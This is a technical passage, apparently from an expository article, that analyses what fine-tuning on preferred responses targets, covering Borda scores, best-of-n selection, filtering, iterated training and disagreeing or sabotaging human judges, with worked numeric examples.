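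The advantage disappears when nobody judges the pairs. Some developers take the chosen responses from a good model and the rejected ones from a bad model, without comparing them. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the two draws are independent, the fitted reward is the logarithm of the good model's probability divided by the bad model's. Suppose the good model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the rejected responses come from the sampler, the fitted reward for C is 2.71 higher than for A. If they come from a model that produces all three equally often, it is only 0.92 higher. The target of supervised fine-tuning is the good model in both cases, because the bad model's responses no longer affect which responses are chosen.

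This does not contradict Theorem 1, which assumes that the judge's preferences stay fixed while the pairs change. Here the "judge" is just the label of the source, so replacing the bad model changes the judge's preferences.

For the same reason, experiments that replace the rejected responses after the comparison provide little evidence about the effect of opponents. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, held the chosen responses fixed, varied the quality of the rejected ones and found that DPO's performance changed little. Supervised fine-tuning would not have changed, because its training set would have been the same, but stronger opponents during the comparison would have produced a different set of winners.

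### Two annotators with opposite tastes

Theorem 1 assumes that all the choices come from a single preference distribution. Dumoulin and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. Their simulation has two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, and each follows the Luce choice rule perfectly. For each comparison, the simulation picks an annotator at random, choosing the iced-coffee drinker with probability 2/5, and serves that annotator two coffees at random temperatures. It records which coffee the annotator prefers, but not which annotator made the choice.

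They then fitted a model that assumed a single annotator. It put its probability between the two peaks, on lukewarm coffee that neither annotator wanted. The same procedure recovered both peaks when one simulated annotator liked both temperatures, so the two peaks alone did not cause the failure. With two annotators, strong but opposite preferences cancel out, and the recorded preference for many pairs is close to one half.

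They repeated the test with language models trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark. One model was trained on sentences of under 50 tokens and supplied 32,768 pairs. Two others, trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and of 30 to 50 tokens, served as annotators. When each label came from one of the two annotators at random, the tuned model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either of them. When all the labels came from a single annotator whose preference distribution was an equal mixture of the other two annotators' distributions, the tuned model produced both short and long sentences, as intended. In the coffee simulation, the researchers separated the two annotators without knowing who gave which label, but the same approach failed with the language models.

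These experiments fitted preference probabilities. In a small example, supervised fine-tuning on the winners moves in the same direction, but not as far. Suppose a sampler serves cold, lukewarm and hot coffee equally often. The iced-coffee drinker gives them strengths of 18, 9 and 1, the other drinker reverses these strengths, and each judges half of the pairs. Lukewarm coffee is nobody's favourite, but it beats cold coffee 62% of the time and hot coffee equally often. The fine-tuning target is therefore 0.307 cold, 0.385 lukewarm and 0.307 hot. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same data, with its strengths normalised to sum to one, gives lukewarm coffee 0.446. The fine-tuning target is less wrong here mainly because it stays closer to the sampler.

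### The average win probability as a Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the main result for learning from human feedback on what a fitted reward measures when no single reward explains the choices. They prove that when preferences depend on something missing from the data, such as who the annotator was, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda count, or average win probability. The Borda count is named after a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others the voters place below it. Siththaranjan et al. note that Rajkumar and Agarwal had explored similar results in 2014 for settings without hidden information.

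Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the opponents uniformly from a finite list. The survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, states the theorem for any sampling distribution, as long as both responses come from it. The Borda score is then exactly w(y). Their proof takes two steps. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative is zero, which means that

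w(y) = Σ μ(y') σ(r(y) − r(y')).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher w. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry.

When both responses in each pair come from the same sampler, the ratio chosen(y)/μ(y) is 2w(y), so supervised fine-tuning on the winners promotes responses in the same order as the reward model ranks them. In both cases, a response's place in that order depends on the responses it is compared with, which is the main weakness of a Borda score.

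Suppose a user asks what to cook and the possible answers are steak, pasta and plain rice. Of the annotators, 60% prefer steak to pasta and pasta to rice. The other 40% are vegetarians, who prefer pasta to rice and rice to steak. Steak beats pasta with probability 0.6 and rice with probability 0.6, while pasta always beats rice. The majorities contain no cycle, and steak wins against each of the others. Its Borda score is nevertheless not always the highest:

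| Opponents | w(steak) | w(pasta) | w(rice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pasta | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| All three equally often | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| All rice | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Pasta ranks first whenever more than 20% of the opponents are rice. The annotators' preferences between steak and pasta stay the same, but pasta gains more than steak from facing rice because the vegetarians rank steak below even plain rice. If the sampler produces all three answers equally often and the developer keeps only its wins, the target shares of steak, pasta and rice are 0.545, 0.455 and 0 against pasta, and 0.286, 0.476 and 0.238 against rice, so the most common answer changes from steak to pasta. Under Bradley–Terry, changing the opponents could not change the ranking by w.

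The sampler also affects a reward model when both answers in each pair come from it. In that case, the fitted reward is higher for pasta than for steak once rice makes up more than 20% of the sampler's output. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the fit is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the judge's preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. Frequent comparisons therefore affect the fit more than rare ones.

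The share of rice may have little to do with anyone's preferences. A language model can recommend plain rice in dozens of slightly different wordings. If a developer removes exact duplicates and then samples evenly from the rest, each wording counts as a separate opponent and pasta's score goes up. Halpern and colleagues call such near-copies clones and report a proof by Procaccia and others that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward learning is sensitive to them. The proposed remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so a group of paraphrases shares roughly the weight of one answer. Someone still has to choose the measure of similarity that determines which answers count as close.

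A Borda score also does not measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it can be written as the share of opponents that an annotator ranks below the response, averaged over annotators. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, while the low-income minority would benefit greatly from the information. It therefore gets a low Borda score even though its expected benefit is higher. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of expected benefits from comparisons alone, so better training on the same data would not solve this problem.

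Their simulation makes the gap between the two measures easy to calculate. Each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. Its utility is a if a is below 0.8, and otherwise 2a or zero with equal probability. The expected utility is always a, so the best alternative is a = 1. By direct calculation, however, the Borda score is 0.55 for a = 1 and 0.89 for a = 0.79. The fitted utilities in their experiment closely matched the Borda scores, not the expected utilities.

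Annotators can also exploit the rule. In the dinner example, pasta has the highest score when all three opponents are equally common. If the steak lovers falsely claimed to prefer rice to pasta, pasta's score would drop from 0.63 to 0.43 and steak would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known property of Borda voting.

The two methods differ in how they respond to a small change in the scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three responses and three types of people, whose preferences form a cycle when the types are equally common. If one type is slightly less common than the others, one response gets a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximises reward without a penalty gives that response every time. With a shortfall of 3 percentage points in that type and a uniform sampler, direct calculation gives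 the leading response a w of 0.5075, and its share in the likelihood target rises from 0.333 to 0.338.

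## Changing the number of candidates, the filter and the number of rounds

When the judge picks one of two draws from the same sampler, a response can be at most twice as common among the winners as among the draws. A developer who wants a larger shift can show the judge more candidates, discard some of the winners, or sample from the trained model and repeat the process. All three strengthen the selection, but each also changes the target in ways the developer may not want.

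### More candidates per prompt

Suppose the judge sees K independent draws from the sampler and picks one by the Luce choice rule. The winner is equally likely to come from any of the K draws, which gives the formula that Ferbach and colleagues derive:

chosen(y) = μ(y) × E[ K s(y) / (s(y) + s(Y₁) + … + s(Yₖ₋₁)) ], with k = K.

Here Y₁ to Yₖ₋₁ are the other K − 1 draws and E averages over them. With K = 2, the formula reduces to 2μ(y)w(y). The target can give a response at most K times its probability under the sampler, compared with twice for K = 2. If the sampler solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 30 candidates can raise the target's success rate to at most 3%.

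When K is very large, a fraction μ(y) of the candidates are copies of y, and each copy wins with probability proportional to s(y). As K grows, the target therefore tends to μ(y)s(y), or equivalently μ(y) exp(r(y)), after normalisation. The sampler's wins against a very strong opponent have the same limit, which gives shares of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 in the three-response example. Adding candidates cannot move the target beyond this limit, because a larger set contains more copies of A as well as of C, and the judge sometimes picks A.

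This selection rule also has a name of its own. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes it as a way to answer users without any training: draw n responses, then pick one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where the temperature λ controls how strongly the choice favours high rewards. At λ = 1 and n = K, this produces exactly the target above. The paper proves that

KL(limit ‖ target with K candidates) ≤ log(1 + V/K),

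where V is the variance of the strength s(y) over the sampler's responses, divided by the square of its mean. The bound is therefore O(1/K), meaning that it shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by K. In the example V is 0.98, so the bound for four candidates is 0.219 nats. The actual divergence is 0.056.

The paper also states that the 1/K rate cannot be improved in general, but direct calculation contradicts this for a finite set of responses with fixed strengths. In that case, each share differs from its limit by an amount of order 1/K. KL divergence is roughly quadratic in small differences, so the divergence shrinks like 1/K². The paper's bound still holds, but it is looser than necessary.

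The number of candidates needed depends on the spread of rewards. If all rewards lie within a range R, a second form of the bound is sinh²(R/2)/K. In the example, R is 2.2 and this bound is 1.8/K. When R is 10, it is about 5,500/K, which is too loose to be useful until K reaches the thousands.

### A judge who always picks the best

A reward model that ranks the candidates and keeps the top one behaves differently from a Luce judge. This is ordinary best-of-n sampling, the limit of the soft version as λ goes to zero. Its distribution is easy to write down if no two responses tie. A response wins when the other n − 1 draws are all worse, so the target is n μ(y) Q(y)^(n−1), where Q(y) is the probability that a single draw is no better than y. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give its win rate against the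 sampler as

n / (n + 1),

and its KL divergence from the sampler as log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 2 this win rate is the ceiling of 2/3 found earlier, and the same symmetry argument gives the general formula.

With ties, the KL formula is only an upper bound. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that earlier work treated it as exact. Gui and colleagues argue that the gap is small for language models, because any particular long response is very unlikely. The gap is larger in the three-response example, where the KL divergence of best-of-4 from the sampler is 0.522 nats and the formula gives 0.636.

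All four draws are A with probability 0.6⁴ = 0.130, and none is C with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so the best-of-4 target is (0.130, 0.527, 0.344). The table compares this target with the Luce targets, with every win rate measured by the original Bradley–Terry judge.

| Selection | Candidates | A | B | C | Win rate against the sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce | 2 | 0.462 | 0.375 | 0.163 | 0.545 |
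| Luce | 4 | 0.362 | 0.404 | 0.235 | 0.583 |
| Luce | no limit | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.636 |
| Noiseless | 2 | 0.360 | 0.450 | 0.190 | 0.575 |
| Noiseless | 4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 0.659 |
| Noiseless | no limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.815 |

Four candidates with a noiseless judge give better results here than any number of candidates with a Luce judge. A developer with the budget for more annotation may therefore gain more from making each choice reliable, for example by taking a majority vote among several people, than from showing each person more candidates.

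Meta used 10 to 30 candidates per prompt for Llama 3. The formulas give a win rate of 0.91 for 10 candidates and 0.97 for 30, with a KL divergence of at most 1.4 and 2.4 nats respectively. These win rates apply when the reward model that selected the responses also judges them. The win rate may be lower with a different judge.

### Filtering the winners

A developer can also keep the comparisons as they are and train on only some of the chosen responses. Common filters keep a chosen response if its score is high enough, or if it beat the rejected response by a wide enough margin. Zhang and Ranganath's Theorem 5.2 covers all such filters.

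Let a(y) be the probability that y, once sampled and compared with a fresh draw, ends up in the training set. The target is then proportional to μ(y)a(y), so its win rate is E[a w]/E[a], where E averages over the sampler. Since the average of w is one half, this equals

win rate = 0.5 + Cov(a, w) / E[a],

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses that the filter tends to keep are also ones that tend to win. Without any extra filter, a equals w, the covariance becomes a variance, and the result is the earlier formula for training on all chosen responses.

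| Kept for training | Pairs kept | A | B | C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chosen response | 100% | 0.462 | 0.375 | 0.163 | 0.545 |
| Winners of pairs with two different responses | 54% | 0.189 | 0.528 | 0.283 | 0.634 |
| Chosen responses at least as good as B | 54% | 0 | 0.697 | 0.303 | 0.683 |
| Winners of pairs whose rewards differ by ln 9 | 12% | 0.100 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.772 |
| Chosen responses as good as C | 16% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.815 |

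The second and third rows keep almost the same number of pairs, but the score filter does better because it removes every A. The margin filter in the fourth row keeps only comparisons of A with C. It still keeps A when the judge picks A over C, and it removes every B because B is never far enough from the response it is compared with. A developer who wants to keep a range of acceptable answers should therefore be careful with margins.

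Zhang and Ranganath observe that the win rate rises when the filter selects fewer responses or when its choices follow the judge's preferences more closely. However, selecting fewer responses does not help by itself, because discarding half of the records at random halves both the covariance and E[a], which leaves the target unchanged.

A filter can make the model worse than the sampler. Suppose a developer keeps only short chosen responses, and A is always short, B half the time and C one time in ten. The covariance is then negative. The target of (0.694, 0.282, 0.024) wins only 46% of comparisons against the sampler, even though every response in the training set won its comparison.

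### How filtering changes the mix of prompts

When the filter drops a prompt's pairs, that prompt has less influence on the loss. Theorem 5.2 doesn't account for this, because it averages over the prompts at their original frequencies.

For example, a developer might sample pairs of responses to two equally common prompts, an easy one that the sampler answers correctly 90% of the time and a hard one that it answers correctly 10% of the time. The judge always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. If the developer keeps only the pairs whose chosen response is correct, 99% of the easy pairs and 19% of the hard ones remain. The hard prompt's share of the training records falls from 50% to 16%.

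A filter that requires one correct and one wrong answer keeps 18% of the pairs for both prompts, so their balance stays the same. It favours prompts of medium difficulty, keeping 50% of pairs when the sampler is right half the time but only 2% when it is right 1% of the time.

With unlimited capacity and data, this would not matter for any prompt that keeps some records, since the model could reach the target for each prompt separately. A real model has to divide its capacity, so it will fit the prompts with more records more closely. The developer can restore the balance by using the same number of records per prompt, or by dividing each record's weight by the share of its prompt's pairs that passed the filter. Neither remedy helps a prompt that has no records left. Raising K avoids the problem, because each prompt still yields one chosen response.

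### Repeating the procedure

After one round of training, the developer can sample new pairs from the trained model, have them judged and train on the new winners. If each round reaches its target distribution exactly, the next round samples from that distribution. With first-round shares of 0.462, 0.375 and 0.163, the average win probabilities against responses sampled from the trained model are 0.341, 0.575 and 0.779. Multiplying each share by its win probability and doubling the result gives second-round shares of 0.315, 0.431 and 0.254.

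| Rounds of pairs | A | B | C | Win rate against the original sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.375 | 0.163 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.431 | 0.254 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.183 | 0.444 | 0.373 | 0.652 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.317 | 0.648 | 0.740 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 0.811 |

B gains at first, while most of its opponents are A, and then declines as C becomes more common.

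Running t rounds of pairs gives the same distribution as a knockout tournament with 2^t candidates from the original sampler, because each later round compares winners of the previous one. Ten rounds correspond to 1,024 candidates. C wins this knockout 98% of the time, because a weak response would have to win ten comparisons in a row, while a Luce judge who saw all 1,024 candidates at once would choose C less than 38% of the time. With a noiseless judge, the two procedures give the same result, so two rounds of pairs are exactly best-of-4.

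After t rounds, a response's share can be at most 2^t times its original share. After ten rounds this limit is 1,024 times, which hardly constrains a response that the original sampler produces once in 1,000 attempts. A response that the original sampler never produces still has a probability of zero.

Ferbach and colleagues prove where this process ends. For any K of two or more, each round raises the model's average strength by at least

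((K − 1)/K) × Var[s] / (largest s).

In the example, the first round has to add at least 0.31 to the average strength of 2.4, and it adds 0.65. Since the average cannot rise forever, the variance must go to zero. The model ends up producing only responses with the highest reward, provided the original sampler gave them some probability. If several responses share the highest reward, they keep their original relative proportions.

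Everything else disappears, however small its disadvantage. The judge in the example prefers B to C one time in four, but B's share still goes to zero. A developer who wants varied answers, or a model that reflects how divided people are, has to stop early.

The number of rounds controls the strength of the selection. In the limit of large K, each round multiplies the current distribution by s(y), so t rounds give a distribution proportional to μ(y)s(y)^t, or μ(y) exp(t r(y)). Ferbach and colleagues identify this with the optimum of the KL-regularised reward objective at β = 1/t, with the original sampler as reference. Smaller candidate sets need more rounds. When rewards are close together, direct calculation shows that a round multiplies the distribution by about exp((1 − 1/K) r(y)), so pairs (K = 2) need about twice as many rounds as very large sets.

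### Ten rounds on CIFAR-10

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. They started from an image generator trained on the dataset. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, simulated users kept 2,500 of them by Luce choice, and the generator trained on the images they kept.

In the first experiment, the reward was five times the probability that a separate classifier assigned to the image showing an aeroplane. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to aeroplanes and the average reward rose steadily, as the theory predicts.

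The second experiment is more worrying for a developer because its reward favoured no particular class and measured only the classifier's confidence in its best guess. The reward rose again, but the class proportions became increasingly uneven because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress and missed the growing imbalance.

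Most of the plotted results come from a single run, though three repetitions in the appendix varied little. The experiment also simulated the judges with a fixed reward, so it shows that a real network can follow the predicted path, but not that it would do so with human judges.

### Mixing in reference data

A developer can slow the collapse by adding data from a fixed reference distribution in every round, such as the original training data or samples from the original model. If α is the share of reference data, the next model is

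α × reference + (1 − α) × chosen responses from the current model.

When the judge compares pairs and the reference is the original sampler, the example settles at (0.552, 0.323, 0.125) with α = 0.75 and at (0.448, 0.340, 0.212) with α = 0.5. Neither run approaches pure C, which the example would reach without reference data.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results for a process that starts at the reference distribution. The average strength stays above that of the reference, and if α is greater than (K − 1)/K, the KL divergence from the reference stays below a fixed bound in every round. At α = 0.75 and K = 2 the bound is 0.405 nats, far above the example's final divergence of 0.006 nats.

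A bounded distance still allows the distribution to keep changing indefinitely within the bound. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, show that this cannot happen above the same threshold. Every starting point leads to the same final distribution, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The threshold is high, requiring more than half of the data to be reference data with two candidates and more than 90% with ten. It is not known whether the process always converges below the threshold, although the example converges at exactly one half.

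Zhao and colleagues obtain a formula for the final distribution as K grows without limit, which holds for any positive α if the reference gives some probability to the highest-reward responses. In the example with α = 0.5, the formula gives (0.333, 0.213, 0.454). B ends up below its original share of 0.3, and A keeps a third of the output only because the reference data continues to include it.

They also show that reference data protects against small errors in the reward. Without this data, two responses with equal rewards keep their relative shares forever, but if one reward is even slightly higher, the other response eventually disappears. A tiny change in the reward can therefore completely change the final model.

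### Judges who disagree or sabotage

These results for fixed rewards leave out judges with different tastes. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a mixture of two groups, in which a fraction φ of the choices come from people with a different reward. They have in mind a company that pays people to make bad choices on a competitor's platform, but the same mathematics describes honest disagreement. For very large K, one round turns the current distribution p into

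p(y) × [ (1 − φ) s(y)/S + φ s̃(y)/S̃ ],

where s̃ is the second group's strength, and S and S̃ are the averages of s and s̃ under p.

We can apply this formula to the two coffee drinkers from the previous section, who each judged half of the pairs. With pairs, lukewarm coffee usually beats either alternative, and repeated rounds leave only lukewarm coffee. With very large sets, lukewarm coffee loses about 4% of its share in the first round and eventually vanishes, leaving half cold and half hot. This happens because an iced-coffee drinker given a pair often has to choose between lukewarm and hot, while a large set almost always includes the drinker's favourite. Changing K can therefore reverse the direction of training, which cannot happen when all judges share one reward.

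Large sets also help saboteurs. Suppose the second group wants the worst answer and assigns A, B and C strengths of 1, 1/3 and 1/9. With pairs, their choices act like flipped labels, and C still takes over eventually if they make less than half of the choices. With very large sets, direct calculation shows that C takes over only if they make less than 10% of the choices, because a saboteur can still find and pick a rare A among the candidates once C dominates. If saboteurs make a quarter of the choices, the process settles at about 19% A and 81% C.

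Wei and Zhang give a condition that applies for any K. If the covariance between the two groups' strengths under the current model is zero or positive, the average strength according to the honest users is certain to rise in that round. If the covariance is negative, the average may fall or oscillate. They reach a similar conclusion for mixtures with real data and warn that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because it gives a lower bound that is uninformative when the covariance is negative. Real data may still limit the damage, but the bound does not prove that it does.

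Zhao and colleagues instead model disagreement by adding random noise to each candidate's reward. For very large K, the process then favours the response with the highest strength averaged over the noise. Because they draw the noise independently for each candidate, their model suits a judge with wandering attention better than one with stable tastes. A judge with stable tastes would apply the same likes and dislikes to every candidate in the set, which Wei and Zhang's formula describes better. The choice of model matters because averaging strengths first gives more influence to people who report extreme strengths, while Wei and Zhang's formula gives each group influence in proportion to the choices it makes.

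### Judges whose preferences follow the model

People who see a model's output every day may come to like it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this effect by moving users' preferences a small step towards the average features of the model's output after each round. The best response is then no longer fixed, and the process can end at any single response, with the model producing only that response and users preferring it to everything else.

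The theorem guarantees that the process will converge on a response if the model already produces it most of the time and users already strongly favour it. It does not show that a small early lead is enough.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Users who initially preferred cats produced mostly cats. This shows that the outcome depended on the starting preferences, but it shows little about the effect of drift, because the same users would also have selected aeroplanes or cats if their preferences had not drifted. The lock-in remained when the researchers varied the speed of the drift.

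With 90% reference data, both groups of users ended with nearly equal shares of all ten classes. The paper also proves that enough reference data leads to a single outcome from any start, but the proof relies on worst-case constants. With this experiment's settings, the theorem applies only if the chosen images make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. They made up 10%, so the theorem does not cover the stability observed in the experiment.

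The composition of the reference data matters as well as its amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. Uniform reference data did not achieve this when it made up half of the training data, but reference data weighted towards the four classes did when it made up a third.

### Preferences that form a cycle

The proofs of convergence to a highest reward assume that one exists. The cyclic judge from earlier prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8, so no response is best. The natural compromise is a model that produces all three equally often, which no other model can beat more than half the time. Repeated training on the winners of pairs moves the model away from this equal mix.

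Write a, b and c for the current shares. A's average win probability is 0.5 + 0.3(b − c), so one round multiplies the shares as follows:

- A by 1 + 0.6(b − c)
- B by 1 + 0.6(c − a)
- C by 1 + 0.6(a − b)

The three factors add up to 3, so their average is 1. Positive numbers with an average of 1 have a product below 1 unless they are all equal, and these factors are equal only when a = b = c. The product abc therefore falls in every round unless the mixture is already balanced, where abc is largest. The divergence KL(balanced mixture ‖ current model) equals −(1/3) log(27abc), so it rises whenever abc falls.

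If training starts from the original sampler, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A is the most common response for the first five rounds. C, which beats A, overtakes it in round 6 and reaches 83% by round 10. B overtakes C in round 15. The swings grow wider and each leader stays ahead for longer, so which response dominates the final model depends on when the developer stops. The judge prefers each new leader to the previous one, and each round's model beats the previous one on average, so comparing successive models would not reveal the problem, but comparing the latest model with a much older one could.

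Adding balanced reference data can stop the spiral. Near the balanced mixture, one round of pairs multiplies small deviations by about 1.058, and reference data multiplies them by 1 − α, where α is its share of the round. The balanced mixture is therefore stable against small disturbances once reference data makes up about 6% of each round. The reference data has to be balanced, but a developer who does not know that the judge's preferences form a cycle has no obvious reason to choose balanced data.

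## Testing the target against the stated goal

With one round of pairs from a single sampler, the target of training on chosen responses is chosen(y) = 2 μ(y) w(y). This target always meets one of the five goals a developer may have. It meets the other four only under conditions that rarely hold, although training toward it often moves the model in the right direction.

### Conditioning on winning

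The target is, by construction, the sampler conditioned on winning, as the derivation from Bayes' rule showed. The match is exact if both responses in every pair are drawn independently from the intended sampler and the developer trains on all the winners.

The first of these conditions is easy to overlook. When a developer fine-tunes a model on the Anthropic dialogues, the target is the distribution of winning responses from the unknown model that wrote them, because the developer's own model does not appear in the formula. Suppose the developer's model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the training data come from the sampler in the three-response example. Conditioning the developer's model on winning against itself would give 0.090, 0.255 and 0.655, but the training target is 0.462, 0.375 and 0.163. Reaching that target would lower the model's win rate against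 the example's sampler from 0.672 to 0.545.

### Highest reward and highest win rate

A model maximises expected reward only if every response it gives has the highest reward. Even the worst response wins half of its comparisons with copies of itself, so w(y) is at least μ(y)/2, and the target gives positive probability to every response the sampler can produce. After one round, the target therefore maximises expected reward only if the sampler already did.

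The condition for the highest win rate against a fixed opponent is similar. All of the sampler's responses must have the same win probability against that opponent, and no other response may have a higher one. Responses can tie in this way even when the judge has strong preferences. For example, if the opponent gives the cyclic judge's three responses equally often, each wins exactly half the time, so every mixture of the three is optimal.

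It is also possible to calculate how far the target gets. For any quantity g(y), such as reward, length or correctness, subtracting its average under the sampler from its average under the target gives

Σ chosen(y) g(y) − Σ μ(y) g(y) = 2 Cov(w, g),

because the average of w is one half. The covariance is over the sampler's responses. In the example, expected reward rises from 0.55 to 0.77, while the maximum is 2.20.

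Under Bradley–Terry, w rises with reward, and so does the win probability against any other opponent. The covariance is positive whenever rewards differ, so the target beats the sampler on both goals. Without Bradley–Terry, training can lower the win rate against a particular opponent. For example, with the cyclic judge and the original sampler, the win rate against a model that always answers C drops from 0.41 to 0.36, because training makes A more common and A usually loses to C.

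### Two properties of an objective

Zhang and Ranganath name two properties an objective should have if the developer cares about win rate. Win-rate correspondence means that any improvement in the objective also improves the win rate. Win-rate consistency means that the model with the best value of the objective also has the highest possible win rate. An objective that is itself a win rate has both properties. Zhang and Ranganath allow an increasing transformation h of the preference probabilities, so "win rate" here can mean the average of h(P(y ≻ y')).

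Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses has neither consistency nor correspondence. It is not consistent because the model that minimises its loss is the target, which still gives inferior responses. The lack of correspondence matters during training as well as at the end. In the example, a model with shares of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 beats the sampler 63.6% of the time, yet its loss on the chosen responses is higher, at 1.168 nats compared with 1.063 for the untouched sampler. A developer who selected checkpoints by their loss on held-out chosen responses would reject the better model.

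The two measures give different results because a win rate weights each response by how often the model produces it, while the likelihood loss weights it by how often it occurs among the winners. Response A makes up 46% of the winners, and the logarithm in the loss heavily penalises giving a common response too little probability.

With a KL penalty, Zhang and Ranganath use a weaker definition of consistency, which only requires the optimum to have the highest win rate among models no further from the reference. The target nearly meets this standard. It lies 0.043 nats from the sampler and wins 54.51% of comparisons, while direct calculation gives 54.53% for the best model at the same distance. For a noiseless judge and responses that never tie, Gui and colleagues derive the highest win rate possible at each KL divergence, and best-of-two sampling falls less than one percentage point short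 of it. The target's low win rate is therefore mostly due to how close it stays to the sampler.

### A KL-regularised optimum for a different reward

The KL-regularised reward objective has its optimum at π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), after normalisation. Since w(y) = exp(log w(y)), the target has the same form:

chosen(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(log w(y)).

So for any judge, including one with cyclic preferences, the target is the exact optimum for the reward log w(y), with β = 1 and the sampler as reference.

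*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) contains a general form of this result. The paper defines the goal as sampling from a model conditioned on the response being "good", and shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reaches this goal if the reward is the log-probability of being good. In the paper, a response is good if the judge prefers it to a fixed reference response. If the reference is instead a random draw from the sampler, the probability of being good equals w(y), which gives the result above.

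A developer usually has the Bradley–Terry reward r in mind, not log w. The target is the optimum for r at β = 1 only if

log w(y) = r(y) + constant

for every response that the sampler produces. When opponents come from the sampler, this never holds under Bradley–Terry unless all rewards are equal. If one response is three times as strong as another, its average win probability is always less than three times as high. The condition becomes exact only in the limit of very strong opponents, when the developer keeps just the sampler's wins.

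For other values of β, the condition becomes log w(y) = r(y)/β + constant. If the sampler's responses have only two different rewards, some β always satisfies it, since a straight line passes through any two points. With three or more, a single β would fit them all only by coincidence. In the example, the steps from A to B and from B to C raise the reward equally, but the first corresponds to β = 2.27 and the second to β = 4.14. The method thus applies a heavier penalty to improvements among good responses than to improvements among bad ones.

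The target also differs slightly from the win-rate objectives that Zhang and Ranganath study. One of them uses h = log, so it averages log P(y ≻ y') over the opponents, whereas the target here takes the logarithm of the average. With β = 1, that objective gives 0.445, 0.383 and 0.172 in the example. If there is only one possible opponent, the two rewards are the same.

### The approximate value of β

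Although no single β fits exactly, one fits well when the sampler's rewards are close together. Let δ be the difference between a response's reward and the sampler's average reward, and suppose that a Luce judge picks one of K candidates. In the formula that Ferbach and colleagues derive, the response's share is multiplied by the average of

K exp(δ) / (exp(δ) + exp(δ₁) + … + exp(δₖ₋₁)), with k = K,

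where δ₁ to δₖ₋₁ belong to the other candidates. When all these differences are small, exp(δ) is about 1 + δ, and the fraction is about

1 + δ − (δ + δ₁ + … + δₖ₋₁)/K.

The other candidates have an average δ of zero, so averaging over them leaves 1 + (1 − 1/K)δ, which is about exp((1 − 1/K)δ). The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the share by exp(δ/β), up to normalisation. Comparing the two gives

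β = K/(K − 1).

Pairs therefore act like β = 2 and sets of four like β = 4/3. As K grows, β approaches 1, which agrees with the many-candidate limit.

If the rewards in the example were a tenth as large (0, 0.11 and 0.22), the approximation would be excellent. It predicts shares of 0.583, 0.308 and 0.109, and the exact target is 0.584, 0.308 and 0.108. With the actual rewards it is noticeably too optimistic:

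| | A | B | C | Win rate against the sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted with β = 2 | 0.423 | 0.366 | 0.211 | 0.564 |
| Actual target for pairs | 0.462 | 0.375 | 0.163 | 0.545 |

The gap arises because win probabilities cannot rise above 1. With β = 2, a response three times as strong as another should have √3, or about 1.73, times the other's share. But w rises by a factor of 1.62 from A to B and by only 1.30 from B to C, because B already wins most of its comparisons.

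If a response beats a single opponent with probability p, a small increase in its reward raises log p by 1 − p times that increase, so the effective β is 1/(1 − p). This is 2 for an even match and 10 for a response that already wins 90% of the time. A larger β can compensate for this effect on average but not for each response. In the example, β = 2.77 reproduces the target's expected reward of 0.77, but the resulting shares of 0.474, 0.352 and 0.174 give B too little weight.

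These are strong penalties for reinforcement learning. Zhang and Ranganath ran their experiments with β set to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In the example, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would answer C more than 99.9% of the time.

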